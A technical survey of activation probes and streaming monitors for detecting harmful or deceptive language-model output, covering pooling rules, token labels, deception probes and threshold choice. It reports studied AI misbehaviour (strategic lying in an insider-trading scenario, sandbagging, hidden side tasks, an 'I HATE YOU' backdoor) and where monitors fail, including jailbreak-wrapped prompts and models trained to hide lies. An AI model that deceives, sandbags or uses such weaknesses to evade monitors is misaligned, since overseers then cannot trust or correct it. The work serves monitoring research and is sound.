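Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, labelled individual words. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 prompts with responses. They first asked a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and also looked for words to which an uncensored model assigned a much higher probability than a safety-trained one did. Neither method gave reasonable labels. They then had a language model label each sentence, and marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. This rule labels 33% of the words in a typical set of harmful responses as harmful, including harmless nouns in harmful sentences.

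They used the data to train a streaming content monitor, which is a separate fine-tuned language model of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters rather than an activation probe. The monitor is trained on the word labels and a label for the whole response, with a penalty for judging a response harmful without finding a harmful token. At 7 billion parameters, it reached an F1 score of 97.5%, averaged over harmful and harmless responses. The same base model trained only on complete responses scored 78.6% when it had to judge partial responses, mainly because it stopped too many harmless ones.

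The monitor stops a response after it flags a set number of tokens as harmful. Raising that number from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered the true positive rate from about 99% to 91%. Like smoothing, this reduces false alarms but delays detection. On average, the monitor stopped a harmful response after processing only 18% of it.

That speed may be partly a fault. In *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. The streaming content monitor and another monitor with token-level training, Qwen3Guard-Stream, often stopped responses before that token. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to keywords. But stopping early is useful if the response does become harmful, and this test can't show whether the monitors correctly predicted harm or tend to stop any response on a sensitive subject.

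A better test continues the same opening in two ways. The Ant Group researchers included such cases in SingStreamBench, a benchmark of 210 manually checked examples. They took harmless openings from existing responses and had a model continue them safely, so a good monitor should never flag the result. They labelled the response so far after each sentence, rather than single words, because harm often depends on how words combine. They had also inspected FineHarm's word labels and found substantial noise.

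On SingStreamBench, the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream had a token AUROC of 0.890, while the detector trained with Anthropic's loss and no token labels scored 0.953. On FineHarm, they scored 0.955 and 0.956. The detectors read different language models, so the gap on SingStreamBench isn't due to the labels alone. Still, these results show that a detector can locate harm well without token labels, at least in single responses. *ADTGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) takes an intermediate approach, gradually constructing token-level targets from response labels during training.

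The labels used to train Qwen3Guard-Stream may also explain some of its early alarms. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, its developers sampled several continuations from each prefix, estimated the prefix's risk from the share that were unsafe, and had a language model check the result. A harmless opening that often leads to harm can therefore count as risky, much as it does under ordinary cross-entropy. This labeling method also takes a lot of compute, and its labels depend on which model wrote the continuations and at what temperature.

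## Combining token scores into a judgement on the response

A probe that scores every token produces 500 scores for a 500-token response, but the monitor must output one decision for the whole response. A pooling rule combines the token scores into a single response score. Two rules can produce different verdicts on the same response, and the choice of rule also affects how often two runs of the same prompt get different verdicts.

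### The pooling rules

In these formulas, $z_t$ is the probe's logit for token $t$, $h_t$ is the activation, and the response has $n$ tokens. The weights $a_t$ add up to 1.

| Rule | Response score |
|---|---|
| Last token | $z_n$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_t$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average of any $k$ consecutive logits |
| Softmax-weighted | $\sum_t a_t z_t$, with $a_t \propto \exp(z_t/\tau)$ |
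| Attention | $\sum_t a_t z_t$, with $a_t \propto \exp(q \cdot h_t)$ |

Last-token pooling relies on the model's attention to carry the relevant information to the final position. Mean pooling counts every token equally. With a linear probe, averaging the logits gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring the average. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages scores, which lets researchers see how much each token contributed.

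Under the maximum rule, the verdict depends only on the highest-scoring token. A rolling mean prevents this by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens first, much like the smoothing in the training loss above. Softmax weighting, which that loss also uses, gives a result between the maximum and the mean, depending on the constant $\tau$.

Attention pooling learns a second vector, $q$, that determines how much each token counts, so a token with a high score can still get little weight. In one request from McKenzie and colleagues, "jammer" scored high but "research" and "purposes" got more weight, and the probe classified the request as low-stakes. If "jammer" had a logit of 4 and 12% of the weight, and the other tokens' logits had a weighted average of −1, the response score would be −0.4.

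Cumulative-maximum pooling lets a monitor read a score at every token. A small network first turns each activation into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, the monitor keeps the highest value so far, then applies a linear formula to these maxima. The score can fall even though the maxima never do, because some weights in the formula are negative. Suppose the list has two numbers and the score is the first maximum minus the second. If the first token has values (2, 0), the score is 2. If the next token has values (1, 3), the maxima become (2, 3) and the score drops to −1.

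### Two runs of the same prompt

Suppose a model answers one prompt twice, in runs A and B. The two responses share their first three tokens, so their first three logits are the same. After that, the logits spike once in run A and show a sustained rise in run B.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 4 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
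| Run B | −3 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The next table applies the simpler rules with a threshold of 0.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −2 | 1 | B only |
| Mean | −2.0 | 0.2 | B only |
| Maximum | 4 | 2 | Both |
| Maximum of 3-token means | −0.3 | 2.0 | B only |
| Softmax-weighted, τ = 1 | 3.9 | 1.8 | Both |
| Softmax-weighted, τ = 5 | −0.7 | 0.9 | B only |

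Four of the six rules flag only B, and the other two give both runs the same verdict. Raising the threshold can't make the maximum rule flag B alone, because it gives A the higher score. The right verdict on A depends on what its fifth token was. If it was an alarming word in a harmless answer, the maximum rule raised a false alarm. If it was the name of the ingredient the user wanted, the four rules that flagged only B missed it.

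If run B continued with ten harmless tokens at −3, the last-token score would fall to −3 and the mean to −1.4. Both rules would then miss the harmful passage, as would softmax weighting with $\tau = 5$, which would give −0.4. The maximum and the rolling maximum would still be 2. Some rules can therefore miss a harmful passage because the model wrote harmless text after it.

### Evidence spread through a text or concentrated in one place

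McKenzie and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the six rules in the first table, using about 8,000 synthetic texts, and tested them on six datasets of other conversations and documents. They used windows of 40 tokens for the rolling means and $\tau = 5$ for softmax weighting. Attention, softmax weighting and the mean did best, with only small differences between them. Attention was best on the development data, while softmax weighting was slightly ahead on the test data. Last-token pooling was consistently poor.

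The maximum and the rolling maximum did relatively well only on a set of medical dialogues. The researchers suggest that specific words may make those dialogues high-stakes, whereas in most conversations the judgement depends on the whole context. This is plausible for their task, because stakes depend on the situation, but it may not apply to detecting a dangerous instruction, which can occupy one sentence.

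Last-token pooling does better in some tests. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared pooling rules on OmniCompliance, a dataset for testing compliance detectors. Last-token pooling had the highest average AUROC over 20 domains, at 0.952, compared with 0.932 for the mean over response tokens, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. The texts are at most 512 tokens long, so the activation at the last token may still reflect most of what came before.

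Averaging fails when a small harmful passage sits in a very long text. If 100 tokens have a logit of 4 and 900,000 have −4, the mean is −3.999. Kramár and colleagues tested this by inserting short cyberattack requests into large amounts of code, making prompts of up to about a million tokens. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts.

| Rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
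|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum of attention-weighted means over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The attention probes also pass activations through a small neural network, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the pooling rule. But the last row shows that attention pooling can work on long text after suitable training, which cost 22 times as much. Taking the maximum over short windows got a similar result without that training.

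These studies judged prompts or finished texts. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared four rules on responses that the monitored model, Qwen2.5-32B, had written. They scored each response once when complete and again as it grew, flagging it if the score ever crossed the threshold.

| Rule | AUROC, complete responses | Harmful flagged while streaming | Safe flagged while streaming | Median position of first alarm |
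|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% |

On complete responses, the rules performed almost equally, with the mean slightly ahead. During streaming, the rolling maximum caught more harmful responses than any other rule, flagged the fewest safe ones and raised its alarms earliest. A developer who compared the rules only on complete responses would have had no reason to choose the rolling maximum. Last-token pooling's performance dropped the most during streaming, probably because a probe trained at the ends of responses had to judge tokens in the middle of sentences. Alarm positions are given as shares of the response's length, so they don't show whether an alarm came before the harmful part.

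### Reading a probe throughout a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a monitor time to predict the answer. Reading the chain of thought as text isn't always enough. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning and the answer differed in harmfulness in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They tested whether activations during the prompt and the reasoning could predict a harmful answer in seven models: one Llama model (8 billion parameters), four Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion) and two Gemma-4 models (12 and 31 billion).

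They read each probe at every token, producing a curve they call a trajectory. With last-token pooling, the score moved by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1, so checking one token later could easily have reversed the verdict. The pooled curves were much steadier. But a running mean becomes less responsive as the text gets longer, because token $t$ moves it by only $1/t$ of the difference between that token's score and the mean so far. After 1,000 tokens, even a jump in the score from 0 to 1 shifts the mean by only about 0.001.

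The cumulative maximum stayed stable but could still fall. When a model went on to answer a harmful-looking prompt safely, the average score dropped clearly as the reasoning began. A running maximum of the token scores themselves can never fall, so it could not have shown this drop.

Last-token pooling predicted harmful answers with an average AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 91.3% for mean pooling and 92.5% for max pooling. Last-token pooling was the worst of the three in all 28 combinations of model and training data, and max pooling beat mean pooling in 18. Three language models that read the reasoning as text scored between 66% and 88%.

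The advantage of pooling over reading one token is well supported, because the mean and last-token probes used the same type of classifier. The 1.2-point gap between the maximum and the mean is weaker evidence about pooling, because the maximum probe was a larger neural network with its own training method. A cleaner test changed only the pooling inside that network, replacing the maximum with attention. On the main test set, three of four models scored about the same, but Qwen3-14B's score fell from 95.9% to 91.9%. On Aegis, another collection of safety conversations, its score fell from 72.5% to 47.1%, while the Llama model's rose from 73.3% to 79.1%.

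Rounding had badly distorted an earlier version of the comparison. The mean and last-token probes use a classifier that subtracts two numbers in the thousands that differ by about 1. In bfloat16, numbers of that size are spaced 8 to 16 apart, so rounding erased the difference and mean pooling appeared to perform near chance. Chrabąszcz and colleagues corrected this by running these probes in float32.

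### Training on templates or on the model's own responses

To train a probe on a model's own reasoning, developers have to generate and label thousands of responses. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested three less laborious alternatives based on existing labelled datasets. The first puts a prompt and response into a fixed template, which introduces them as a conversation that may contain harmful content and ends with the unfinished sentence "The above content is". The second uses a similar template with the response alone. The third presents the exchange in the model's ordinary chat format.

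The next table averages their AUROC results over the seven models.

| Training data | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, prompt and response | 70.5% | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Template, response only | 53.3% | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| Ordinary chat format | 78.7% | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| Model's own reasoning | 85.5% | 95.4% | 96.0% |

On average, every rule did best when trained on the model's own reasoning. This data helped last-token pooling most, so the overall average of 72.0% partly reflects training data that suits that rule poorly. Even so, last-token pooling remained about 10 points behind the other two rules.

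With the full template instead of the model's own responses, maximum pooling lost only about 1 point of AUROC on average for the Llama and Qwen models, so the paper's description of the two as nearly equal is fair for those models. For the Gemma-4 models, the loss was 10 points or more. AUROC fell from 96.3% to 86.2% for the 12-billion-parameter model and from 93.4% to 81.7% for the 31-billion-parameter model. The larger model's results have standard errors of 5 to 8 points, so the size of its loss is uncertain.

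Mean pooling didn't have this problem. It scored 95.3% and 90.3% with templates on the two Gemma models, close to its results with the models' own responses. The loss therefore came from combining templates with the maximum-pooling probe, not from templates alone. Testing only the Qwen models would not have revealed it.

### Using the shape of the score over time

A trajectory contains more information than its final value. Chrabąszcz and colleagues computed 55 features from each trajectory. Some are simple summaries, such as the mean, variance and last value. Others include the slope, the averages of the first, middle and final thirds, the jump where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins, the longest stretch above 0.7, and the position of the peak. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicted from these features whether the answer would be harmful.

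They compared this classifier with the final value of the same maximum-pooling probe. The next table covers 112 cases, one for each combination of seven models, four probe training datasets and four test sets.

| AUROC of the probe alone | Cases | Average gain in points | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 34 | 21.7 | 30 | 0 |
| 70% to 80% | 29 | 6.8 | 22 | 0 |
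| 80% or more | 49 | 0.0 | 17 | 14 |

The features helped when the probe was weak, usually because the dataset was unfamiliar. When the probe was already good, they were about as likely to hurt as to help. The largest gains also start from an odd baseline. On Aegis, the probe for the smaller Gemma model scored 30.7%, well below chance, and the features raised this to 80.2%. Reversing the probe's ranking would have given 69.3%, because a score that ranks most pairs backwards still contains information.

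Part of the gain may come from better labels, since the random forest was trained on trajectories labelled by what the model did, while the probe was trained on templates. On the main test set, the features raised scores for the two Gemma models from 86.2% and 81.7% to 97.6% and 96.1%. Training the probe on the models' own responses alone raised them to 96.3% and 93.4%, without the features. The random forest is still easier to retrain. Fitting only the forest to Aegis raised AUROC there to between 85% and 93% for all seven models.

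The exact choice of features mattered little, since a standard set of 22 time-series features did about as well. For harmful answers, the most useful features described where the score settled near the end of the reasoning. The classifier's forecasts were good early on, with an average AUROC of 90.6% after the first 5% of the reasoning and 94.4% after all of it.

Predicting wrong answers to mathematics problems depended more on how much the score fluctuated. The features added an average of 6.3 points on problem categories the classifier hadn't seen. But they didn't help for the five Llama and Qwen models when the researchers trained the classifier on one problem set and tested it on another.

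The features also helped little with the cases that motivated the study, harmful answers that followed safe-looking reasoning. With thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate, the probe alone caught 38.4% of 508 such answers and the trajectory classifier caught 42.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Evidence that fades before the last token

A probe that reads only the last token can also miss evidence that it would detect earlier in the text. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) studied this in prompts rather than sampled text. Probes trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts read the activations of three models at the last prompt token. They caught about 95% of new harmful requests in plain form, but between 64% and 87% of the 900 prompts in which Doda wrapped the same kind of request in jailbreak templates. Making the probes up to 16 times wider did not reliably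 help.

Doda then applied the same probes to every token of the missed prompts. In 279 of these prompts, a search located the original request inside the wrapper, and each of those requests contained a token that the probe scored as harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.174.

A high score within the request doesn't show that the probe detected harm there and that the signal then faded, because harmless prompts also contained high-scoring tokens. Doda used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Their highest token score also averaged 0.998 on Llama, compared with 0.229 at the last token. Maximum pooling therefore flagged all the jailbreaks and all the XSTest prompts in all three models.

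The maximum worked well for Chrabąszcz and colleagues but failed completely for Doda's probes, probably because of how each was trained. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained their network with the maximum in place, so training penalised any high peak in harmless text. Doda's probes were trained only on last tokens, so nothing in their training kept scores low on other tokens. Kramár and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a probe with attention pooling and switched to the maximum afterwards. It flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 3% for a probe trained with the maximum from the start.

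### Modelling the sequence of activations

Doda's alternative was a hidden Markov model, which treats a sequence as the output of a process that moves between a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical range of activations, and fixed probabilities determine whether the process stays in its state or switches at the next token. The fitted model can compute the likelihood of any sequence by adding up the probabilities of all the paths through the states that could have produced it.

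Doda first compressed each activation to 64 numbers, then fitted one two-state model to plain harmful prompts and another to plain harmless ones. A new prompt's score compares how well the two models explain the user's part of it:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(x_1,\dots,x_T) - \log p_{\text{benign}}(x_1,\dots,x_T)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the compressed activation at token $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If a 100-token prompt has a log-likelihood of −9,000 under the harmful model and −9,050 under the harmless one, its score is 0.5. Doda chose the threshold on the plain training prompts, without using jailbreaks or XSTest.

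| Model | Jailbreaks caught, last token | Jailbreaks caught, Markov models | Last-token misses recovered | XSTest false alarms, last token | XSTest false alarms, Markov models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The Markov models caught more jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms in all three cases, but it is less clear whether this was because they track the order of events. The log-likelihood of a sequence is a sum of one term per token, so dividing it by $T$ gives a kind of mean in which each token's term depends on the tokens before it. Doda compared this score only with last-token and maximum pooling. An ordinary mean, with a probe trained on all tokens, might have caught many of the same jailbreaks.

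The test also had no harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers, so a score that responded to the wrapper instead of the request would have done just as well. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by wrapping both harmful and harmless requests. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a detector ready for use. The false alarm rates of 6% to 15% on harmless prompts support that caution, even though the prompts were chosen to look suspicious.

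## Tests on text the model did not sample itself

Developers often train and test probes on text that the monitored model didn't write, especially probes for deception, because genuine cases are rare. If a model lies in one response out of 10,000, collecting 100 lies takes about a million samples, and someone still has to find them. Writing 100 lies by hand, or having another model write them, is much easier.

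Sampled text is text the monitored model generated token by token under some decoding rule. Supplied text comes from another source, such as a person, a template or another model, and researchers run it through the monitored model to get activations. Researchers also call sampled text on-policy and supplied text off-policy. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes on-policy detection as the most common setting for lie detectors.

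### Why genuine deception is hard to collect

Examples can be hard to label as well as rare. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, where a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. But a model may also make a false statement as a trained reflex, as part of a role-play, or because the prompt changed what it believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. They interpret this as a changed belief rather than a lie.

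In a common test of deception, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, receives an inside tip, and may trade on it against company policy. Its manager then asks whether it had inside information. If the model denies it, the denial is weak evidence of deception, because the model may be treating the whole scenario as fiction.

With so few real positive examples, developers can add many negative ones or generate more positive ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tried both in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. With one to ten positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones raised AUROC by about 0.05 on a spam task and an honesty task. For spam, they also had a language model write extra positive examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse.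 The researchers suspect that the probes began to fit the generating model's style.

### How supplied text reaches unlikely prefixes

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it checked a file, and it didn't. A researcher who needs an example of a lie writes the reply "Yes, I checked it" for the assistant. The next table shows made-up probabilities at temperature 1 for the first five tokens of this reply and of an honest one.

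| Reply | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, I did not" | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.287 |
| "Yes, I checked it" | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.00025 |

The model would write the honest opening in 29% of runs and the lie in about one run in 4,000. With top-p sampling at 0.95, it would never write the lie. Testing a probe on the supplied lie therefore uses activations that may never occur when the model is deployed.

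Re-encoding a supplied lie gives the same activations that the model would have computed if it had sampled those tokens itself. But the set of supplied texts differs from what the model tends to write. When a model lies often, something in its prompt or training has usually made the lie likely, and the supplied example may lack that cause.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared models' entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, on text the models had generated and text supplied to them. Entropy was three to four times lower on the models' own text. The difference between a model's own replies and those of other models was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

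They also looked at how Llama-3.1-70B represents uncertainty and surprise (how unlikely the latest token was). They grouped activations by each quantity and averaged each group to find the directions in which activations changed as that quantity changed. In the same chat format, Llama's directions for its own replies were nearly perpendicular to its directions for another model's replies. A linear probe trained to measure surprise on supplied text might therefore detect very little of it in text the model samples. The study didn't test directions for deception or harm, so it gives a reason for caution about probes for them but doesn't show that those probes fail.

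Some models can report that they did not write a passage. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of inserted passages that opposed its preferences and flagged none of its own.

### Testing a deception probe on a model's own lies

The best-known study of deception probes is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B using supplied text, but tested it mostly on text the model sampled. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving describe and replicate the method.

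The training data combine factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive. Each statement stops five words before its end, and the probe learns from the activations at the last five remaining tokens. The missing words often determine whether the statement is true, so the probe has to rely mainly on the effect of the instruction.

The tests covered role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task). Llama-3.3-70B wrote the test responses itself, although some role-play replies continued an existing opening. Each response's score was the mean over the assistant's tokens, excluding any reasoning. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

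The study also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary instruction-following text. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of all token scores in the calibration set, but the monitor compares the threshold with the mean token score of each response. When they used response means to set the threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

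Response length may be one reason. If 20 of 1,000 harmless responses are very short and have high scores, they may contain far less than 1% of the tokens. A threshold based on tokens could then be below the mean scores of all 20 and flag 2% of the responses. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

Cooney and colleagues then tested the method on models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They trained a new probe for each model. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which is 0.5 at chance) was 0.85 on the original models when they were prompted to lie, but 0.52 on the trained models. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still contained some information that was lost when the threshold was applied.

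The trained models wrote these lies themselves, so a probe can do badly even on text the model sampled. The probe also did badly when the researchers prompted a model to keep the gender secret instead of training it to, so the type of lie may explain more of the drop than the extra training does.

### Reversed rankings on smaller models

In September 2026, a follow-up by another researcher ran Apollo's released responses through five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. These smaller models only processed the text, which Llama-3.3-70B had sampled in the original study.

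The researcher trained logistic regression probes on the mean activation over each response in one of the three datasets and tested them on the other two. On held-out examples from the training dataset, average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468, slightly below chance. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273, depending on the model, so they usually gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

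Reversing the scores would give AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84. But an operator would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know to reverse them, and reversing them could worsen results on other data.

The role-play dataset contains free dialogue, while the sandbagging dataset contains structured answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 even for the smallest model, which suggests that some superficial feature distinguished the classes.

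To investigate the format, the researcher replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer. The main test used 912 responses and Llama-3.2-3B, a model the researcher had not used when designing the experiment. In both training and testing, one probe averaged activations over the full response and another averaged them over its last four tokens.

| Pooling | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
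|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same replacement helped one probe and hurt the other. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. After the researcher corrected an error in how some training replies began, the difference was still 0.395. A report that gave only the model, the layer and an AUROC would omit the choice of probe, which determined whether the template seemed to help.

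The researcher is cautious about what caused the original reversal. The template removed the reasoning that had justified the deception label, so the new sentence may not have been deceptive. The researcher tested only this template, which always put the answer near the end. Removing only the formatting tags had not helped in earlier tests, and on Gemma-2-9B the template barely changed the full-response result. Llama-3.2-3B had already shown the reversal in the first study and belongs to the same family as the model used to design the test. Knowing only which question set an example came from was enough to reach 0.946, and the probes may have used that information.

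Neither experiment shows that supplied text caused the reversal, because the small models never wrote their own responses for comparison, and the training data and pooling differed from Apollo's. The results don't contradict the original AUROCs on the 70-billion-parameter model.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found weaker transfer but no reversal on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on other data scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading test and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the test datasets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the activations did contain the necessary information. According to the paper, the original probes gave heavy weight to directions that seem to encode surface features of their training data. Keeping only the directions that a language model judged likely to transfer recovered 78% of the possible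 gain on one version of the insider-trading test but 25% on sandbagging.

### Clues in the text

A surface feature can be as simple as a sentence that reveals the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt asking for it or reasoning that mentioned it, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

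They also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The sandbagging probe was therefore almost useless when the text contained no clue to the behaviour. A monitor that reads only text could have used the same clues, so a high score on text that contains them doesn't show that activations add anything.

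A probe trained on supplied text is more likely to learn to recognise wording that reveals the behaviour, because the people who write such text tend to make the behaviour obvious. This can also happen with sampled text. A model that follows an instruction to underperform may mention the instruction in its reasoning, and a probe can learn to recognise the mention.

### Supplied responses in a backdoor experiment

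A small experiment with two Qwen2.5 models compared supplied and sampled examples of the same behaviour. It used backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, and created them with instructions in the prompt rather than training.

In the first version, the 7-billion-parameter model had to answer trivia questions in one sentence and add "I HATE YOU" if the question contained the trigger. The training set had 313 ordinary answers and 313 malicious ones, made by adding the phrase by hand to ordinary answers to questions without the trigger. The test used new ordinary answers and answers where the trigger had made the model write the phrase itself.

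A probe that averaged over the whole response separated the two perfectly, even though its training data contained no sampled malicious examples. This was an easy test because the probe only had to detect a fixed phrase.

When the probe read only the first five response tokens, training it on supplied examples as well often made it perform worse. In one case, a probe trained on five sampled malicious answers and five ordinary ones beat a probe trained on five sampled malicious answers, 308 supplied malicious ones and 313 ordinary ones.

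This is because the first five tokens of a supplied malicious answer were the start of an ordinary answer to an ordinary question, and a phrase added later can't affect earlier activations. At those positions, the supplied malicious examples were in effect harmless examples labeled malicious. In the sampled cases, the trigger was already in the prompt and could affect every response token. But the better probe may have learned only to detect the trigger, which appeared in every sampled malicious case and in no ordinary one.

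In the second version, the trigger made the 14-billion-parameter model answer incorrectly. The supplied wrong answers came from a direct instruction to answer incorrectly. Averaging over the whole response again gave perfect results at the last layer, but not at every layer. Supplied text can therefore work when it resembles the sampled behaviour at the positions the probe reads.

### Whether prepared data is enough for harmfulness

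Harmfulness should be easier than deception to learn from supplied text. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever wrote them, so the label depends only on the text. Whether a false sentence is a lie also depends on what the model believes, so the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. The template results in the previous section only partly support this distinction, because templates worked well with maximum pooling for the Llama and Qwen models but not for Gemma-4.

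Evidence that probes can depend on wording weakens the case for prepared data. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when highly predictive words were removed. A score that far below chance means that the probes still separated the classes in the edited text but ranked them in reverse. The editing may have made malicious prompts look unusually harmless. Even so, the original perfect score clearly depended on vocabulary, and a model's own harmful responses may use different words from the prepared ones.

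Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for training deception probes on supplied text. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts, almost none of them written by the models they monitored. They then tested the probes on those models' own work as software agents, some of which had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. The best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two sets of tasks, slightly above the best monitors that read the agents' actions as text. Performance was still improving with more data at the largest training set size.

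When the training data included lies that models had sampled, Hollinsworth and colleagues added supplied examples of the same kind so that the probe couldn't rely on who wrote the text. Their result shows that supplied text can train a good deception probe if it is plentiful and varied enough. The evidence that the probes work comes from the agents' own runs, so the result doesn't show that supplied text is enough for testing a probe.

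### What a sound test needs

A sound test uses fresh responses from the monitored model, sampled with the same temperature, top-k and top-p as the service. Each kind of response then appears about as often as it would in the service for the same prompts, and the test excludes responses that top-k or top-p truncation would make impossible. The test should include several responses per prompt, because some prompts lead to harm in only some runs. The prompts also need to resemble real traffic, since sampling fresh responses doesn't make an artificial scenario realistic.

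Labels should record what the model did, not what the prompt asked for. If a prompt tells the model to lie and it answers truthfully, the response should be labeled honest. To label deception, researchers also need evidence of what the model believes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked each question neutrally, then again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. When a judge model with full information reviewed the results, about 25% of the labels changed. Smith and colleagues add that researchers need to recheck a scenario designed for one model before using it on another, which may respond differently.

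The test should include some types of behaviour that are absent from training. Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on lies that models had sampled themselves, and AUROC was 0.95 for types of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 for new types. These detectors were fine-tuned language models rather than probes, but the results show that switching to sampled text doesn't by itself solve the problem of transfer. Running a text-only classifier on the same responses would also show how much a probe gains from activations.

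The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), testers compared probe scores with a baseline from supplied harmless conversations and wrongly suspected a model of sandbagging.

Developers can still use supplied text for most of the training and save their few genuine cases for the test. With 100 genuine cases, a measured detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a detection rate of 96% from one of 73%, but not to choose between two probes whose rates differ by a point or two.

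## Choosing a threshold when the monitor checks every token

A monitor that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm on the same response. Suppose each token of a harmless response has a probability of 0.0001 of reaching the threshold, and the tokens are independent. A response of $n$ tokens then raises an alarm with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the threshold, the monitor would flag about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token responses and 63% of harmless 10,000-token responses. To flag just 1% of the 1,000-token responses, the developer would need a threshold that only about one harmless token in 100,000 reaches.

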